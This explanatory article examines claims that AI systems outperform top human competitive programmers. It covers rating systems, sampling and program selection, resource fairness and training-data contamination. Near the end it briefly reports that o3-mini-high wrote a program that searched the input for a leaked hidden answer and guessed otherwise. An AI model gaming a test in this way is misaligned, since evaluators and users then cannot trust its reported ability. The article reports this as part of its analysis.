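Very few people come near these ratings. The Codeforces user 123gjweq2 counted 89,352 active users in 2024, defined as those who had entered at least six contests and competed in the previous six months. Their median rating was 1143. A rating of 3000 was at the 99.93rd percentile, so about 60 of them had reached it.

Their ratings also move a lot. Just before Round 1094 in April 2026, Codeforces listed turmax fifth with a rating of 3559. After the round, turmax was no longer in the top ten, where the lowest rating was 3376, so turmax had apparently lost at least 183 points in one contest. According to the formula, a drop of 183 points turns an even match into one that turmax wins 26% of the time, but nobody's skill falls that much in an afternoon.

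These swings come from the way Codeforces updates ratings. In *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System*, rng_58 (2017) calculated that about a quarter of a new rating comes from the latest contest. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) proposes a system that, unlike the Codeforces one, limits how far one unusual result can move a rating. The proposed system also predicted results more accurately on the site's records of about 1,000 contests. Whether a model "would rank eighth in the world" therefore depends partly on the week someone checks the list.

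Rating inflation would be a problem for comparisons over several years, because AI ratings are measured against human ratings. MikeMirzayanov built two safeguards into the Codeforces rating system. It shifts everyone's rating changes so that they add up to slightly less than zero, then takes up to about ten more points from each contestant if the highest-rated group has gained overall. If anything, ratings seemed to be falling in 2020. BOOBA (2020), in *Codeforces rating deflation?*, found that the 1,406 participants in one Division 1 round lost 8.4 points each on average.

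Ratings at the top of the list haven't inflated recently either. An earlier top ten, shown with the post *Tourist is no longer Tourist*, ran from 3856 to 3431, about 60 points higher at both ends than the list from May 2026. The post describes how tourist lost 11 points after finishing second and fell below 4000, the threshold for a special rank that Codeforces had named after him. By May 2026 he had lost more than 500 further points. Drift in the scale can't explain a fall that large, but it is unclear how much is due to weaker play and how much to stronger rivals.

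### The rating of a constant winner

If a system comes first in every contest, its best-fitting rating is the value of r that makes this product as large as possible, with one factor for each human opponent in each contest:

∏ 1 / (1 + 10^((R_i − r)/400))

Every factor increases with r, and the product approaches 1 without reaching it. A rating of 5000 fits the results better than 4000, and 6000 fits better still, so no rating fits best, although the results can rule out low ratings.

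The rating of an actual Codeforces account would keep climbing too. If the system's expected place is 1 + e, where e is small, and it wins, the geometric mean of its expected and actual places is √(1 + e), or about 1 + e/2. For a system far above everyone else, halving e takes 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 rating points. Codeforces adds half of that, so the system gains about 60 points with each win, minus small corrections against inflation. After a while, the account's rating mostly reflects how many contests the system has entered.

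Ratings can also be inaccurate at the top of the scale. In 2016 MikeMirzayanov investigated why tourist's rating was rising so quickly and found a bug in the published code. When the program calculated a contestant's new rating, it included that contestant among the opponents, so tourist was getting credit for beating himself. The bug affected hardly anyone below the very top, which is probably why nobody had noticed it.

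### What a winning streak supports

A winning streak still gives a useful lower bound on a system's chance of winning a contest. A system that wins each contest with probability p wins n in a row with probability p^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, we can rule out any p that would produce the streak less than 5% of the time. For three wins in three contests, the lowest remaining p is about 37%, the solution of p³ = 0.05.

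The right-hand column below gives the rating that would produce each win rate against the ten people on the May 2026 list.

| Straight wins | Lowest win rate compatible with them | Matching rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3470 |
| 3 | 37% | 3890 |
| 5 | 55% | 4020 |
| 20 | 86% | 4300 |
| 59 | 95% | 4500 |

Three straight wins against this whole field would be strong evidence that a system is better than Benq, who would win three in a row only about 4% of the time, but they would not show that it wins reliably. GrandCode has won three straight rounds, but only Round 1088 had a field meant to include the best players, so the lower bound on its win rate against such a field is 5%.

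The calculation assumes that the contests were chosen in advance and that all the results were reported. A system that wins half its contests has a 51% chance of winning three in a row at some point in ten contests, so a developer who could choose which three to report could often show a perfect record.

To collect 59 wins, a system would have to win every Division 1 round on Codeforces for about two years at the 2025 pace. Its developer would have replaced it several times by then. A single loss raises the requirement to 92 wins in 93 contests.

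A count of wins also leaves out the margin of victory. OpenAI's system won the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final by 8,300 points to 4,300, which is stronger evidence than a one-minute win would have been. How much stronger depends on how much the system's results vary between contests, and one final isn't enough to measure that.

### Who was beaten

The IOI is for school pupils, so even a first place there would not show how a system compares with adults. The AtCoder final had a far stronger field, but only twelve finalists. AtCoder invited people according to their results in its 2025 Grand Contests, where first place earned 100 points, second place 75 and thirtieth place one. Someone who skipped most of those contests had little chance of qualifying, however strong they were. Finalists also had to travel to Tokyo, and the next person on the list replaced anyone who couldn't.

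AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* lists people with AtCoder ratings from 3019 to 3797. The fifth-ranked qualifier is missing, and the last two places went to those ranked 13th and 14th. Benq, who ranked first on Codeforces that spring, was also absent. Of the ten people on the Codeforces list, only jiangly, tourist and turmax appear among the finalists under the same names. Maroonrk, fifth on that list, could not compete, having written the problems, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*.

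The highest-placed human in that final was tour1st, a contestant from China rated 3381. Tour1st had hoped to "Reach Top 11" and finished ahead of four people with higher ratings, including tourist, a different contestant, rated 3797. If the best humans can finish one contest in an order so different from their ratings, that contest can't establish a precise order between them and a machine. But the system's lead over tour1st was so large that a few more entrants would probably not have changed the winner.

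It isn't clear who the best human is. Tourist had the highest AtCoder rating of the finalists but was eighth on Codeforces. The two sites have different contests and different groups of contestants, so a 3400 rating doesn't represent the same level of skill on both. AtCoder's heuristic ratings differ even more, because they never fall. AtCoder says they reflect a contestant's best performance rather than the average one, so they are a poor guide to how consistently someone performs.

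### Speed and accuracy in one number

In a standard Codeforces round, a fast contestant can beat someone who solves more problems. For example, a two-hour round might have problems worth 500, 1,250, 1,750, 2,250 and 2,500 points. A machine that solves the first four within two minutes and never solves the fifth scores 5,704 points. A person who solves all five, after 10, 35, 65, 95 and 118 minutes, scores 5,565. The machine ranks higher, and its rating rises accordingly, even though the person also solved a harder problem.

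GrandCode's deliberate wait before submitting shows how large this effect is in real contests. Based on figures from Li and colleagues, the system lost 18% of its points in Round 1089 by waiting, and 9% and 10% in the other two rounds.

AtCoder's final ranks contestants by points and uses time only to break ties, so the machine in the example would have lost. Speed still helps, since a faster contestant can try more ideas in seven hours, but finishing sooner can't make up for having fewer points.

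The share of problems solved measures accuracy better than a Codeforces rating does. OpenAI's o3, whose rating put it among the top 200 active people, solved 72% of the problems in the contests used to test it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that the very best people solved more than 85% of the problems in whichever of those contests they entered.

### One scale for people and models

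Ratings are also based on the assumption that strength is a single quantity, so a contestant who can solve a problem rated 3300 should find one rated 2000 easy. But Codeforces rates problems by how people did on them, and different problems may be hard for a model.

OpenAI's list of results for o3 lets us check this. The last column below shows how many problems a contestant with o3's rating of 2724 should solve, calculated with the formula for problem difficulty.

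| Problem rating | Problems | Solved by o3 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| 2000–2499 | 22 | 20 | 21 |
| 2500–2999 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
| 3000 and above | 24 | 3 | 1 |

The human scale works quite well for o3. The model solved nearly all the problems that people find easy and few of those they find very hard. It did somewhat better than expected on the hard ones, perhaps because it had ten attempts at each problem.

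Individual problems fit much less well. The model solved one problem rated 3300 and another rated 3400, for which the formula gives chances of about 3.5% and 2%. Yet it failed a problem rated 2000, where its chance should have been over 98%. (It also failed two others rated 1900 and 2000, but both were the last problem in their contest, where setters normally put the hardest one, so those ratings are probably wrong.)

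The order of difficulty for o3 was partly different from the order for people. OpenAI generated 1,162 programs for each problem and counted how many were correct. Only one program was correct for the failed problem rated 2000 and nine for a problem rated 1700, but 690 were correct for a problem rated 2900. A problem rated 1300 had fewer correct programs (116) than the one rated 3300 (138). One failure could be bad luck, but these samples are too large for chance to explain the reversals.

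A single number doesn't show a person's strengths and weaknesses either, but a model may be weak in places where no strong human is. In that case, a first place depends partly on which problems the setters chose. Newer systems may have fewer such gaps. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the 2026 final, but five problems are too few to rule out a weakness that appears in one problem out of twenty.

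### Evidence that would be enough

To show that a system reliably beats the best humans under matched limits, organisers would need to announce a series of contests in advance and count every result. The developer would enter one fixed version of the system and publish how many programs it may submit and how much computing power it may use. Most of the top-rated competitors on both Codeforces and AtCoder would have to take part, and the series would need both contests where speed earns points and contests where it only breaks ties.

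The required number of wins depends on what "reliably" means. A 95% win rate is probably too strict, since the best human would win only about a third of contests in a field like this. Five straight wins would show that a system wins more than half the time against everyone at once, and no person on the current list could expect to win that often. Codeforces could hold five Division 1 rounds within a few months, before the system was out of date.

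## How much do extra attempts, time and computing power explain?

A model that writes a correct program only once in a hundred tries can still solve the problem if it gets enough tries or can tell which of its programs is correct. A person in a contest writes a few programs per problem, while AI systems have written thousands, sometimes on hundreds of processors at once. Researchers use the term test-time compute for computing power used to generate and select answers rather than to train the model. It explains a large part of the olympiad scores of 2024 and 2025, but much less of what the best models could do by late 2026.

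### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is accepted when all k are submitted. If a fraction p of a model's programs for a problem is correct, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of correct programs | 10 random submissions | 50 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Practically 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | Practically 100% |
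| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 63% |

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a batch of programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to do this. They generate N programs for a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k programs drawn from the batch include at least one of them:

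pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its problems. If two of 200 programs are correct, the probability that ten chosen at random include neither is (190 × 189) / (200 × 199), or 90.2%, so the estimate of pass@10 is 9.8%.

Using the observed share c/N in the simpler formula gives values that are too low on average. If the true share is 1%, the true pass@100 is 63%. Over many batches of 200 programs, the estimator averages 63%, while the simpler formula with c/N averages only about 55%.

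*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes each program is an independent draw from the model. The estimator therefore doesn't apply to a system that reads the judge's verdict on its first program before writing the second.

Contests limit submissions, so contestants may not submit as many programs as pass@k assumes when k is large. The AlphaCode team therefore also used n@k, the share of problems solved when a system samples k programs but may submit only n of them. If the system submits all k, the score is k@k, which equals pass@k and is the highest score that any method of selecting programs could achieve.

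Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short Python exercises. With one program per exercise, it solved 37.7%. With 100 programs per exercise, at least one was correct for 77.5%. But when the researchers had to pick one of the 100 without seeing the tests, and took the one the model rated most probable, they solved 44.5%. Most of the benefit of the extra programs disappeared because the researchers had no reliable way to tell which one was right.

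### Choosing what to submit

Take the pair-counting exercise again, and suppose a model has written 10,000 programs for it but may submit only ten.

The system first runs all the programs on the sample tests in the problem statement and throws out those that fail. For AlphaCode, this removed about 99% of programs, which would leave 100 here. On about one problem in ten, none of AlphaCode's programs passed.

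Some of the 100 surviving programs are still wrong. On the sample list 4, 3, 1, 3, 2 with target 6, a program that moves both pointers inward after every match, without handling repeated values, still gets the correct answer of 2. The system therefore generates more inputs and clusters together the programs that print the same answers on all of them. For the list 3, 3, 3 with the same target, correct programs print 3 and the faulty ones print 1, which puts them in different clusters. Submitting one program from each cluster keeps the system from using all ten submissions on the same mistake. AlphaCode began with the largest cluster, on the theory that correct programs all give the same answers while wrong ones can differ in many ways.

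Clustering doesn't show which cluster is right. To find out, a system can compare the programs' answers on small inputs with those of a brute-force program, as GrandCode does. Brute force prints 3 for the list 3, 3, 3, which rules out the programs that print anything else. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's o3 learned to do this in training, without anyone building in the step. In one example, it compared a fast program with a brute-force one on random strings of up to four letters.

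This check would miss the error in the program with the 32-bit counter, which fails only when the answer exceeds about two billion. That program gives the same answers as brute force on every small list, so it could still be among the ten.

Good selection can replace a lot of sampling. On CodeContests problems, the larger AlphaCode model solved 31.8% with ten submissions chosen from a million filtered programs. With clustering, it reached the same 31.8% from 100,000. More samples kept helping, but each further gain cost several times as much as the one before:

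| Programs sampled per problem | Solved with 10 submissions, using clustering |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

Extra submissions helped less. With a limit of ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode finished behind an average of 54.3% of participants across three Codeforces runs. When it continued past the limit in two of those runs, the average fell to 48.8%. Part of that difference is because only the limited average includes the first run, which was the weakest of the three. Without the limit, AlphaCode needed 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, up from 2.4 with the limit.

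### Selection at the 2024 and 2025 olympiads

OpenAI's entry at the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi, depended heavily on choosing which of its many programs to submit. The model was a version of o1 with further training on programming, and people designed the procedure for generating and selecting its programs. The system treated every subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for each. It then generated 256 test inputs per subtask, grouped the programs by their answers, and ranked the groups using a learned score, with deductions for failed tests and for groups it had already tried. OpenAI had tuned these deductions on earlier olympiads.

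The system submitted programs for the hardest subtask first, then rotated through the others. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it could discard any program for a harder subtask that gave different answers on the easier inputs.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Clustering and ranking | 213 |
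| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection needed | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Programs with the most computing power behind them | 395.64 |

Only o1-ioi's score of 213 came from the live contest. The gold threshold was about 360, and o1-ioi had written enough correct programs to reach it, but its 50 submissions missed many of them. Its method for choosing submissions gained 57 points over random choice, but the programs it had already written could have earned another 149.

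With o3, OpenAI dropped most of the procedure. It sampled 1,024 programs per problem instead of 10,000 per subtask, didn't split problems into subtasks, and submitted the 50 programs on which the model had spent the most computing power. OpenAI ran this test after the contest, on problems that appeared after the model's training data ended. With 50 submissions, o3 scored higher than o1-ioi did with 10,000, so the better model raised the score more than the extra 9,950 submissions did.

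The same change appears in Codeforces ratings. The o1-ioi model was rated 1807 without special selection, 2092 with a filter on the sample tests, and 2214 with the full procedure. The early version of o3 reached 2724.

Weaker models still gained a great deal from selection. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 IOI problems after the contest, as described in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They generated 5,000 programs for each subtask, clustered them, and entered one program from each cluster in a tournament. The language model compared each entrant with ten randomly chosen opponents and picked the better program each time. They then ordered the submissions by number of wins.

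With 50 submissions per problem, this method scored 446.75, just enough for gold. Choosing at random from the same programs scored 300.10, and starting with the largest clusters, as AlphaCode had done, did no better, at 299.87. Correct programs are rare on problems this hard, and the largest cluster is often made up of programs that share the same mistake.

Generating 5,000 programs is also pointless if 50 are then picked at random, since those are no better than the first 50 the model writes. With the tournament, going from 50 programs per subtask to 5,000 raised the score from 332 to 447. *Large Language Monkeys* found a similar problem with selecting answers in mathematics. When a small model had 10,000 tries instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but selection by majority voting or learned scoring stopped improving at around 100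 tries.

### Nvidia's run at the 2026 olympiad

Nvidia's system for the 2026 IOI also used the judge's feedback. Its method, GenCorrect, splits the 50 permitted submissions for each problem into five rounds of ten.

In the first round, the model reads the problem and writes up to 200 programs. The system discards those that don't compile and picks ten that differ as much as possible. It starts with one program that looks complete, then repeatedly adds the program c that is least like its closest match among the set Z it has already picked:

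next choice = the c that maximizes min over z in Z of [1 − similarity(c, z)]

The system measures similarity by comparing the programs' text, not their behaviour. These ten picks define ten groups, and the system submits the most complete-looking program from each.

The judge returns a score for every subtask. In the next round, the model receives the best score so far on each subtask and several earlier programs. It must pick one unsolved subtask to work on, preferably the one with the most points left, and may borrow from the earlier programs or start again. This suits the IOI, which awards points by subtask.

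For the live run, Ficek and colleagues had the model write 1,000 programs in the last round instead of 200, and the system ran them on 100 generated inputs to choose the final ten. The model could therefore write up to 1,800 programs per problem for 50 submissions. The model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, has 550 billion parameters, and the run used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors at a time.

Nvidia's team, who judged that extra attempts were worth more than the lost accuracy, accepted a weaker model to get them. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision made it 3.7 times as fast, but when it wrote only one program per problem, its average score on the 2025 olympiad fell from 59.4% to 52.8%.

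In a single unofficial run, the system scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human and a gold threshold of 361.12. After the contest, the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect five more times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, but its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run fell below the best human's score.

The paper gives no single-program score for the 2026 problems, so its results on the 2025 problems are the best indirect evidence of how much repeated attempts helped. On those problems, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points with one program per problem, 344 after the first round of ten submissions, and 502 after all five rounds. The gold threshold was 438.3, so without repeated attempts the model would have fallen about 134 points short.

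Feedback made those attempts more productive. Taking the best subtask scores from 200 programs written without feedback gave a total of 505, and GenCorrect scored practically the same with 50 submissions. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects a whole program, the gain was much smaller, from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6, with no improvement after the second round. Ficek and colleagues suspect that a rejection alone gives the model too little information. The two or three remaining problems may also have been too hard for it.

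### What "the same conditions" covers

Nvidia's claim that it followed the contestants' rules is accurate, but those rules don't cover most of the differences between a person and a data centre.

| | Contestant | Nvidia's system |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five hours on each of two days | The same |
| Submissions | 50 per problem, at most one a minute | The same |
| Internet | None | None |
| Work on programs | One at a time | Hundreds at a time |
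| Hardware | One workstation | Up to 760 GPUs |
| Power | A few hundred watts, including the brain's 20 | Very roughly a megawatt at peak |

(The power figures are rough estimates, based on more than a kilowatt for each GPU.)

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, called the 2025 ICPC result "a clean victory for AI" and quoted a statement that the conditions included "identical hidden test cases, time limits, memory constraints, hardware specifications". These terms most naturally describe the judge's computer, which runs submitted programs, so they don't limit the computing power used to write them.

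One view is that extra attempts, time and computing power are part of the system. Contests rank contestants by what they solve within the time limit, without adjusting for expensive coaching or unusual memory. Unlike people, software can run in many copies, so handicapping it would hide one of its real advantages. Someone who needs a hard problem solved by this evening will care about the answer and the price, not how many failed programs came first.

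The opposing view is that a fair comparison needs equal resources. A car covers the distance of a footrace faster than a person, but nobody would conclude that it is a better runner. Similarly, if a developer can raise the score by adding processors, the score partly measures the developer's budget, and two companies with equally good models may finish far apart.

Equal-resource comparisons are hard to define because people and machines have no common unit of resources. Giving both the same energy would exclude almost any large model, while giving both the same money might favour the machine, because ten hours of an expert programmer's time is expensive. Ficek and colleagues describe their result as a "system-level comparison" and not an equal-resource one, which seems right. It supports the claim that Nvidia's whole system outscored every contestant under the IOI's limits, but it doesn't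 show that the model is a better problem solver than Xu Qiwen, program for program. The single-program scores from 2025 suggest that it isn't.

Pooling the humans' results partly compensates for an AI system's ability to work in parallel. Together, the 139 university teams at the 2025 ICPC World Finals solved eleven problems, the same number as the best team alone, because nobody solved Problem C. OpenAI's system solved twelve. At the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, no finalist solved anything that tour1st hadn't, so the twelve finalists' pooled score would still be 4,300 points, against the system's 8,300. Pooling independent attempts wouldn't have changed either result, but a group that divided up the problems in advance might have done better, since a team could then have spent five hours on Problem C.

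Pooling nearly 400 contestants at the 2026 IOI would very likely give a total above 498.27, and perhaps above Nvidia's 535.4. Nvidia's win therefore depends more than any other on how people view parallel attempts.

### One attempt per problem

By November 2026, the best models no longer needed 50 submissions to beat an olympiad winner's score. *IOI* (2026), a benchmark by the AI testing company Vals AI, uses the 18 problems from the 2024 to 2026 olympiads. A model works alone, without internet access. It can compile programs and write its own tests, but it can't consult the judge, and only its final program counts.

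Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, including on all six problems from 2026. Vals AI says those problems came out after the models finished training. The best contestant in Tashkent earned 83% of the points and had access to the judge's feedback throughout.

| Model | Score | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | $5.31 | 8.2 million | 24 min |
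| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | $6.50 | 1.0 million | 32 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% | $1.26 | 1.0 million | 32 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | $2.70 | 2.8 million | 31 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.1% | $5.81 | 18.1 million | 46 min |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.0% | $12.89 | 38.3 million | 60 min |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.9% | $5.02 | 9.5 million | 49 min |
| Kimi K3 | 48.9% | $14.17 | 21.9 million | 258 min |

At these prices, GPT-6 Astra would complete a six-problem olympiad for $39, while ALE-Agent's win in a heuristic contest cost about $1,300. GPT-6 Astra also wouldn't need to work in parallel, because three problems one after another would take it about an hour and a half of a five-hour contest day.

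A token is a word or part of a word, so the number of tokens roughly measures how much text a system processes. Samadi and colleagues used 14.6 billion tokens for six problems, or about 2.4 billion per problem, with half of the tokens going to the tournament. Nvidia's 2026 run probably needed around 150 million per problem, if its programs took as many tokens as they had on the 2025 problems. GPT-6 Astra used one million. Models need different amounts of computing power per token, so these figures can't give an exact ratio of computing power, but those differences are far too small to explain the drop.

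More computing power doesn't explain the newer models' higher scores either. In each of the three pairs in the table where one model replaced another (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3), the successor scored much higher with less than half the tokens and at less than half the cost. Claude Sonnet 5 did poorly partly because, on 13 of the 18 problems, it used its entire output allowance on reasoning before writing any code.

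"One attempt" can still include a lot of trial and error, because the model can run and rewrite its program any number of times before submitting it. The amount depends on the problem. On the mostly easier tasks in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.5% with about 5,800 tokens and one minute per problem. On the olympiad problems, it scored 90.8% with 6.3 million tokens and half an hour per problem.

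Computing power probably still matters on harder problems than these. At the 2026 AtCoder final, OpenAI's system took about three hours to solve Problem D, even with extra computing power for each problem. It is unclear how much computing power the system used, so we can't tell how many of the 4,000 points between it and tour1st came from the model alone.

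## Could the systems have learned the answers from past problems?

Contest sites keep their old problems online, usually with thousands of accepted programs and an editorial that explains the solution. Developers train language models on internet text, which may include answers to the problems later used to test them. Researchers call this contamination. The live contests of 2025 and 2026 used previously unpublished problems, but most published ratings come from past contests, where contamination can inflate scores.

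### Copies, near copies and practice

A model asked to count the pairs of numbers that add up to a target may have been trained on exactly this problem and its editorial, in which case it only has to reproduce a known program. It may instead have been trained on a near copy, such as a problem about a customer who wants to spend a whole voucher on two books, which has a different story but practically the same solution. Or it may never have encountered this task, but use sorting because it was trained on hundreds of other problems in which sorting speeds up a search.

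Solving an exact copy of a problem from the training data is almost no evidence of problem-solving ability. A near copy still requires the model to recognize the known problem behind a different story, which is a contest skill. People also prepare by practicing on past problems, so it is debatable whether training on near copies counts as contamination.

### How evaluators guard against copies

The simplest precaution is to test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI used contests held after the cut-off dates for both stages of its models' training. This excludes exact copies if the dates are right, but they can be slightly wrong. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) note in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* that GPT-4's training included a small amount of material from after its official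 cut-off. A cut-off also doesn't help if the model can search the web during the test, and a new problem can still be a near copy of an old one.

Developers can also search their training data for the test problems. String matching looks for long runs of identical text. An embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. One common measure of the similarity of two vectors a and b is

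(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. OpenAI ran an embedding search as an extra check on its Codeforces problems.

Both kinds of search can miss near copies. The voucher problem shares few words with the pair-counting exercise, and an embedding might place it closer to other texts about shopping. Replacing "pairs" with "subsets", on the other hand, barely changes the exercise's wording but makes it a far harder problem. Roberts and colleagues add that people often post their solutions without the problem statement, so a search for the statement won't find them. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because most developers keep their training data secret.

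A live run on unpublished problems is the best protection against a system having seen the exact problems before, as long as nobody leaks them. But it covers only a few problems, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions once the solutions are public.

### Benchmarks made from recent contests

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 584 problems from Codeforces, ICPC and olympiad contests before solutions appeared online. It classed problems with a Codeforces difficulty of up to 2000 as easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. The models had no tools, so they couldn't run code or search the web. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, solving 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, but no model solved any of the hard ones.

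That zero would be expected from o4-mini-high's rating. The team rated the model at 2116, and a person with that rating would have only a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. The result showed that the models were well below the best humans, but not that they found hard problems harder than people with the same rating would.

Tools and extra attempts also affected the ratings. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts. In the benchmark, ten attempts raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334, though it still solved no hard problems. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the terminal explains most of the remaining gap, because a model can use it to check its programs and look for patterns in small cases.

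Newer models score much higher. Ficek and colleagues tested several in 2026, and GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the LiveCodeBench Pro problems in one attempt. They don't give separate results for the hard problems. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a third-party leaderboard, lists ratings of 2176 for GPT-5 and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A contestant rated 2887 should solve about a third of problems rated 3000, so the zero from 2025 is out of date. However, the original 584 problems were public long before developers released the 2026 models, so they no longer protect as well against contamination.

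In *LiveOIBench*, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 403 problems from 72 contests held by 14 informatics olympiads between 2023 and 2025. With the organisers' own tests, about 60 per problem, and the official results, they could award points for subtasks and rank each model among the human contestants. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and the best one counted.

GPT-5 beat 82% of contestants on average and reached the gold standard (the top 10%) in half the contests. It fully solved 63% of the problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, set to high reasoning, also reached gold in half the contests but beat only 73% of contestants on average, so it must have done worse than GPT-5 in the contests where it missed gold.

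Many olympiads publish their tests and solutions, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it could have trained on some of these problems. But Zou and colleagues found hardly any relationship between the models' results and either a problem's date or its familiarity to the model.

*AetherCode* contains 456 problems from olympiads and ICPC-style contests, 400 from 2024 and 56 from the first months of 2025. It rates difficulty mainly by how many people solved each problem, but doesn't place the models in the human standings. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 35.5% of the problems with one attempt at each. It solved 3.8% of the problems that no contestant solved during the contest, but failed more than a third of the easy ones.

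### Do scores drop after the cut-off?

If a model relies on memorised answers, it should do worse on problems from after its training cut-off. Roberts and colleagues tested this for GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its September 2021 cut-off and 1,378 from after. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared this with the fraction of tests that GPT-4's program passed.

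For the older problems, each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5%, after allowing for difficulty. This is a small effect that would turn a 50% chance into about 51%. There was no clear effect for the newer problems (95% confidence interval −1.4% to +1.4%). If popular problems were just easier for GPT-4, the link should have continued after the cut-off, so memorisation is the more likely explanation.

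The effect was much larger on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers, which are easier for a model to memorise than whole programs. Each step there raised the odds by 47.8%, and GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so puzzles published after the cut-off.

Other comparisons look at the scores directly:

| Model | Problems | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
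| GPT-4 | Easiest Codeforces problems | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek 33B base model | LeetCode, May and September 2023 | About 60% | About 0% |
| o4-mini-high | AetherCode, 2024 and 2025 | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AetherCode, 2024 and 2025 | 33.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | AetherCode, 2024 and 2025 | 4.9% | 1.3% |

The GPT-4 result comes from an informal test by Horace He, which Roberts and colleagues cite, and the DeepSeek result comes from *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024). Drops from solving nearly every problem to solving none are hard to explain without contamination. But *LiveCodeBench* found the DeepSeek drop mainly on LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. A drop on one site therefore doesn't show how inflated a model's scores are elsewhere.

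The AetherCode figures also show why a drop isn't proof of contamination. All 18 models in the paper's results did worse on the 2025 problems. Zheng and colleagues list GPT-4o's cut-off as September 2023, so it should have seen neither year's problems, but its score still fell by almost three quarters. The 56 newer problems were probably harder.

Ratings on LiveCodeBench Pro fell in recent contests too, from above 2300 to around 1900 for o4-mini-high and by nearly 600 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zheng and colleagues suggest that setters may have begun choosing problems that are hard for models in order to deter cheating. A change in contest style could also have contributed.

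The evidence from mathematics is similarly mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on competition problems from before its cut-off. All the models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but some other contests showed no consistent effect or the reverse.

For the strongest recent systems, the drop seems to have disappeared. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got perfect scores on both the older IOI problems and those published after their training. Nvidia's standard method averaged slightly more points on the 2026 olympiad than on the 2025 one, although people seem to have found the 2026 problems harder, since the gold threshold was much lower that year. The two averages may come from different versions of Nvidia's model, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign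 that the model depended on having seen the problems.

### Practice or recall?

Even if its training data contains no copies of the test problems, a model trained on tens of thousands of other problems could succeed by recalling standard methods. Nvidia's training set, for example, contains 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online programming sites.

LiveCodeBench Pro's results by topic partly support this argument. The models did best on "knowledge-heavy" problems, which a contestant can mostly solve by knowing the right technique. In one example, a program has to find where a short string of zeros and ones fits into a longer one with the fewest changes. Checking each position separately takes far too long for strings of a million digits, but the fast Fourier transform, a well-known method, counts the mismatches for all positions at once.

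Most models did much worse on "observation-heavy" problems, which require noticing something specific to the task. In one, two players take turns painting over red and blue cells, and the program must determine who wins. The solver has to work out small games by brute force and notice that the results eventually repeat every 34 cells. The finished program is short, but no standard technique would reveal the pattern. On several kinds of observation-heavy problems, most models' ratings fell below 1500, while people's results varied less between topics.

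A model can also learn the wrong approach from practice. On many interactive problems, people who try to break someone else's program supply the hidden answer as part of the input. The model o3-mini-high once wrote a program that looked for such an answer and printed a guess if it found none. The input in the actual contest didn't contain the answer, so the program could only guess.

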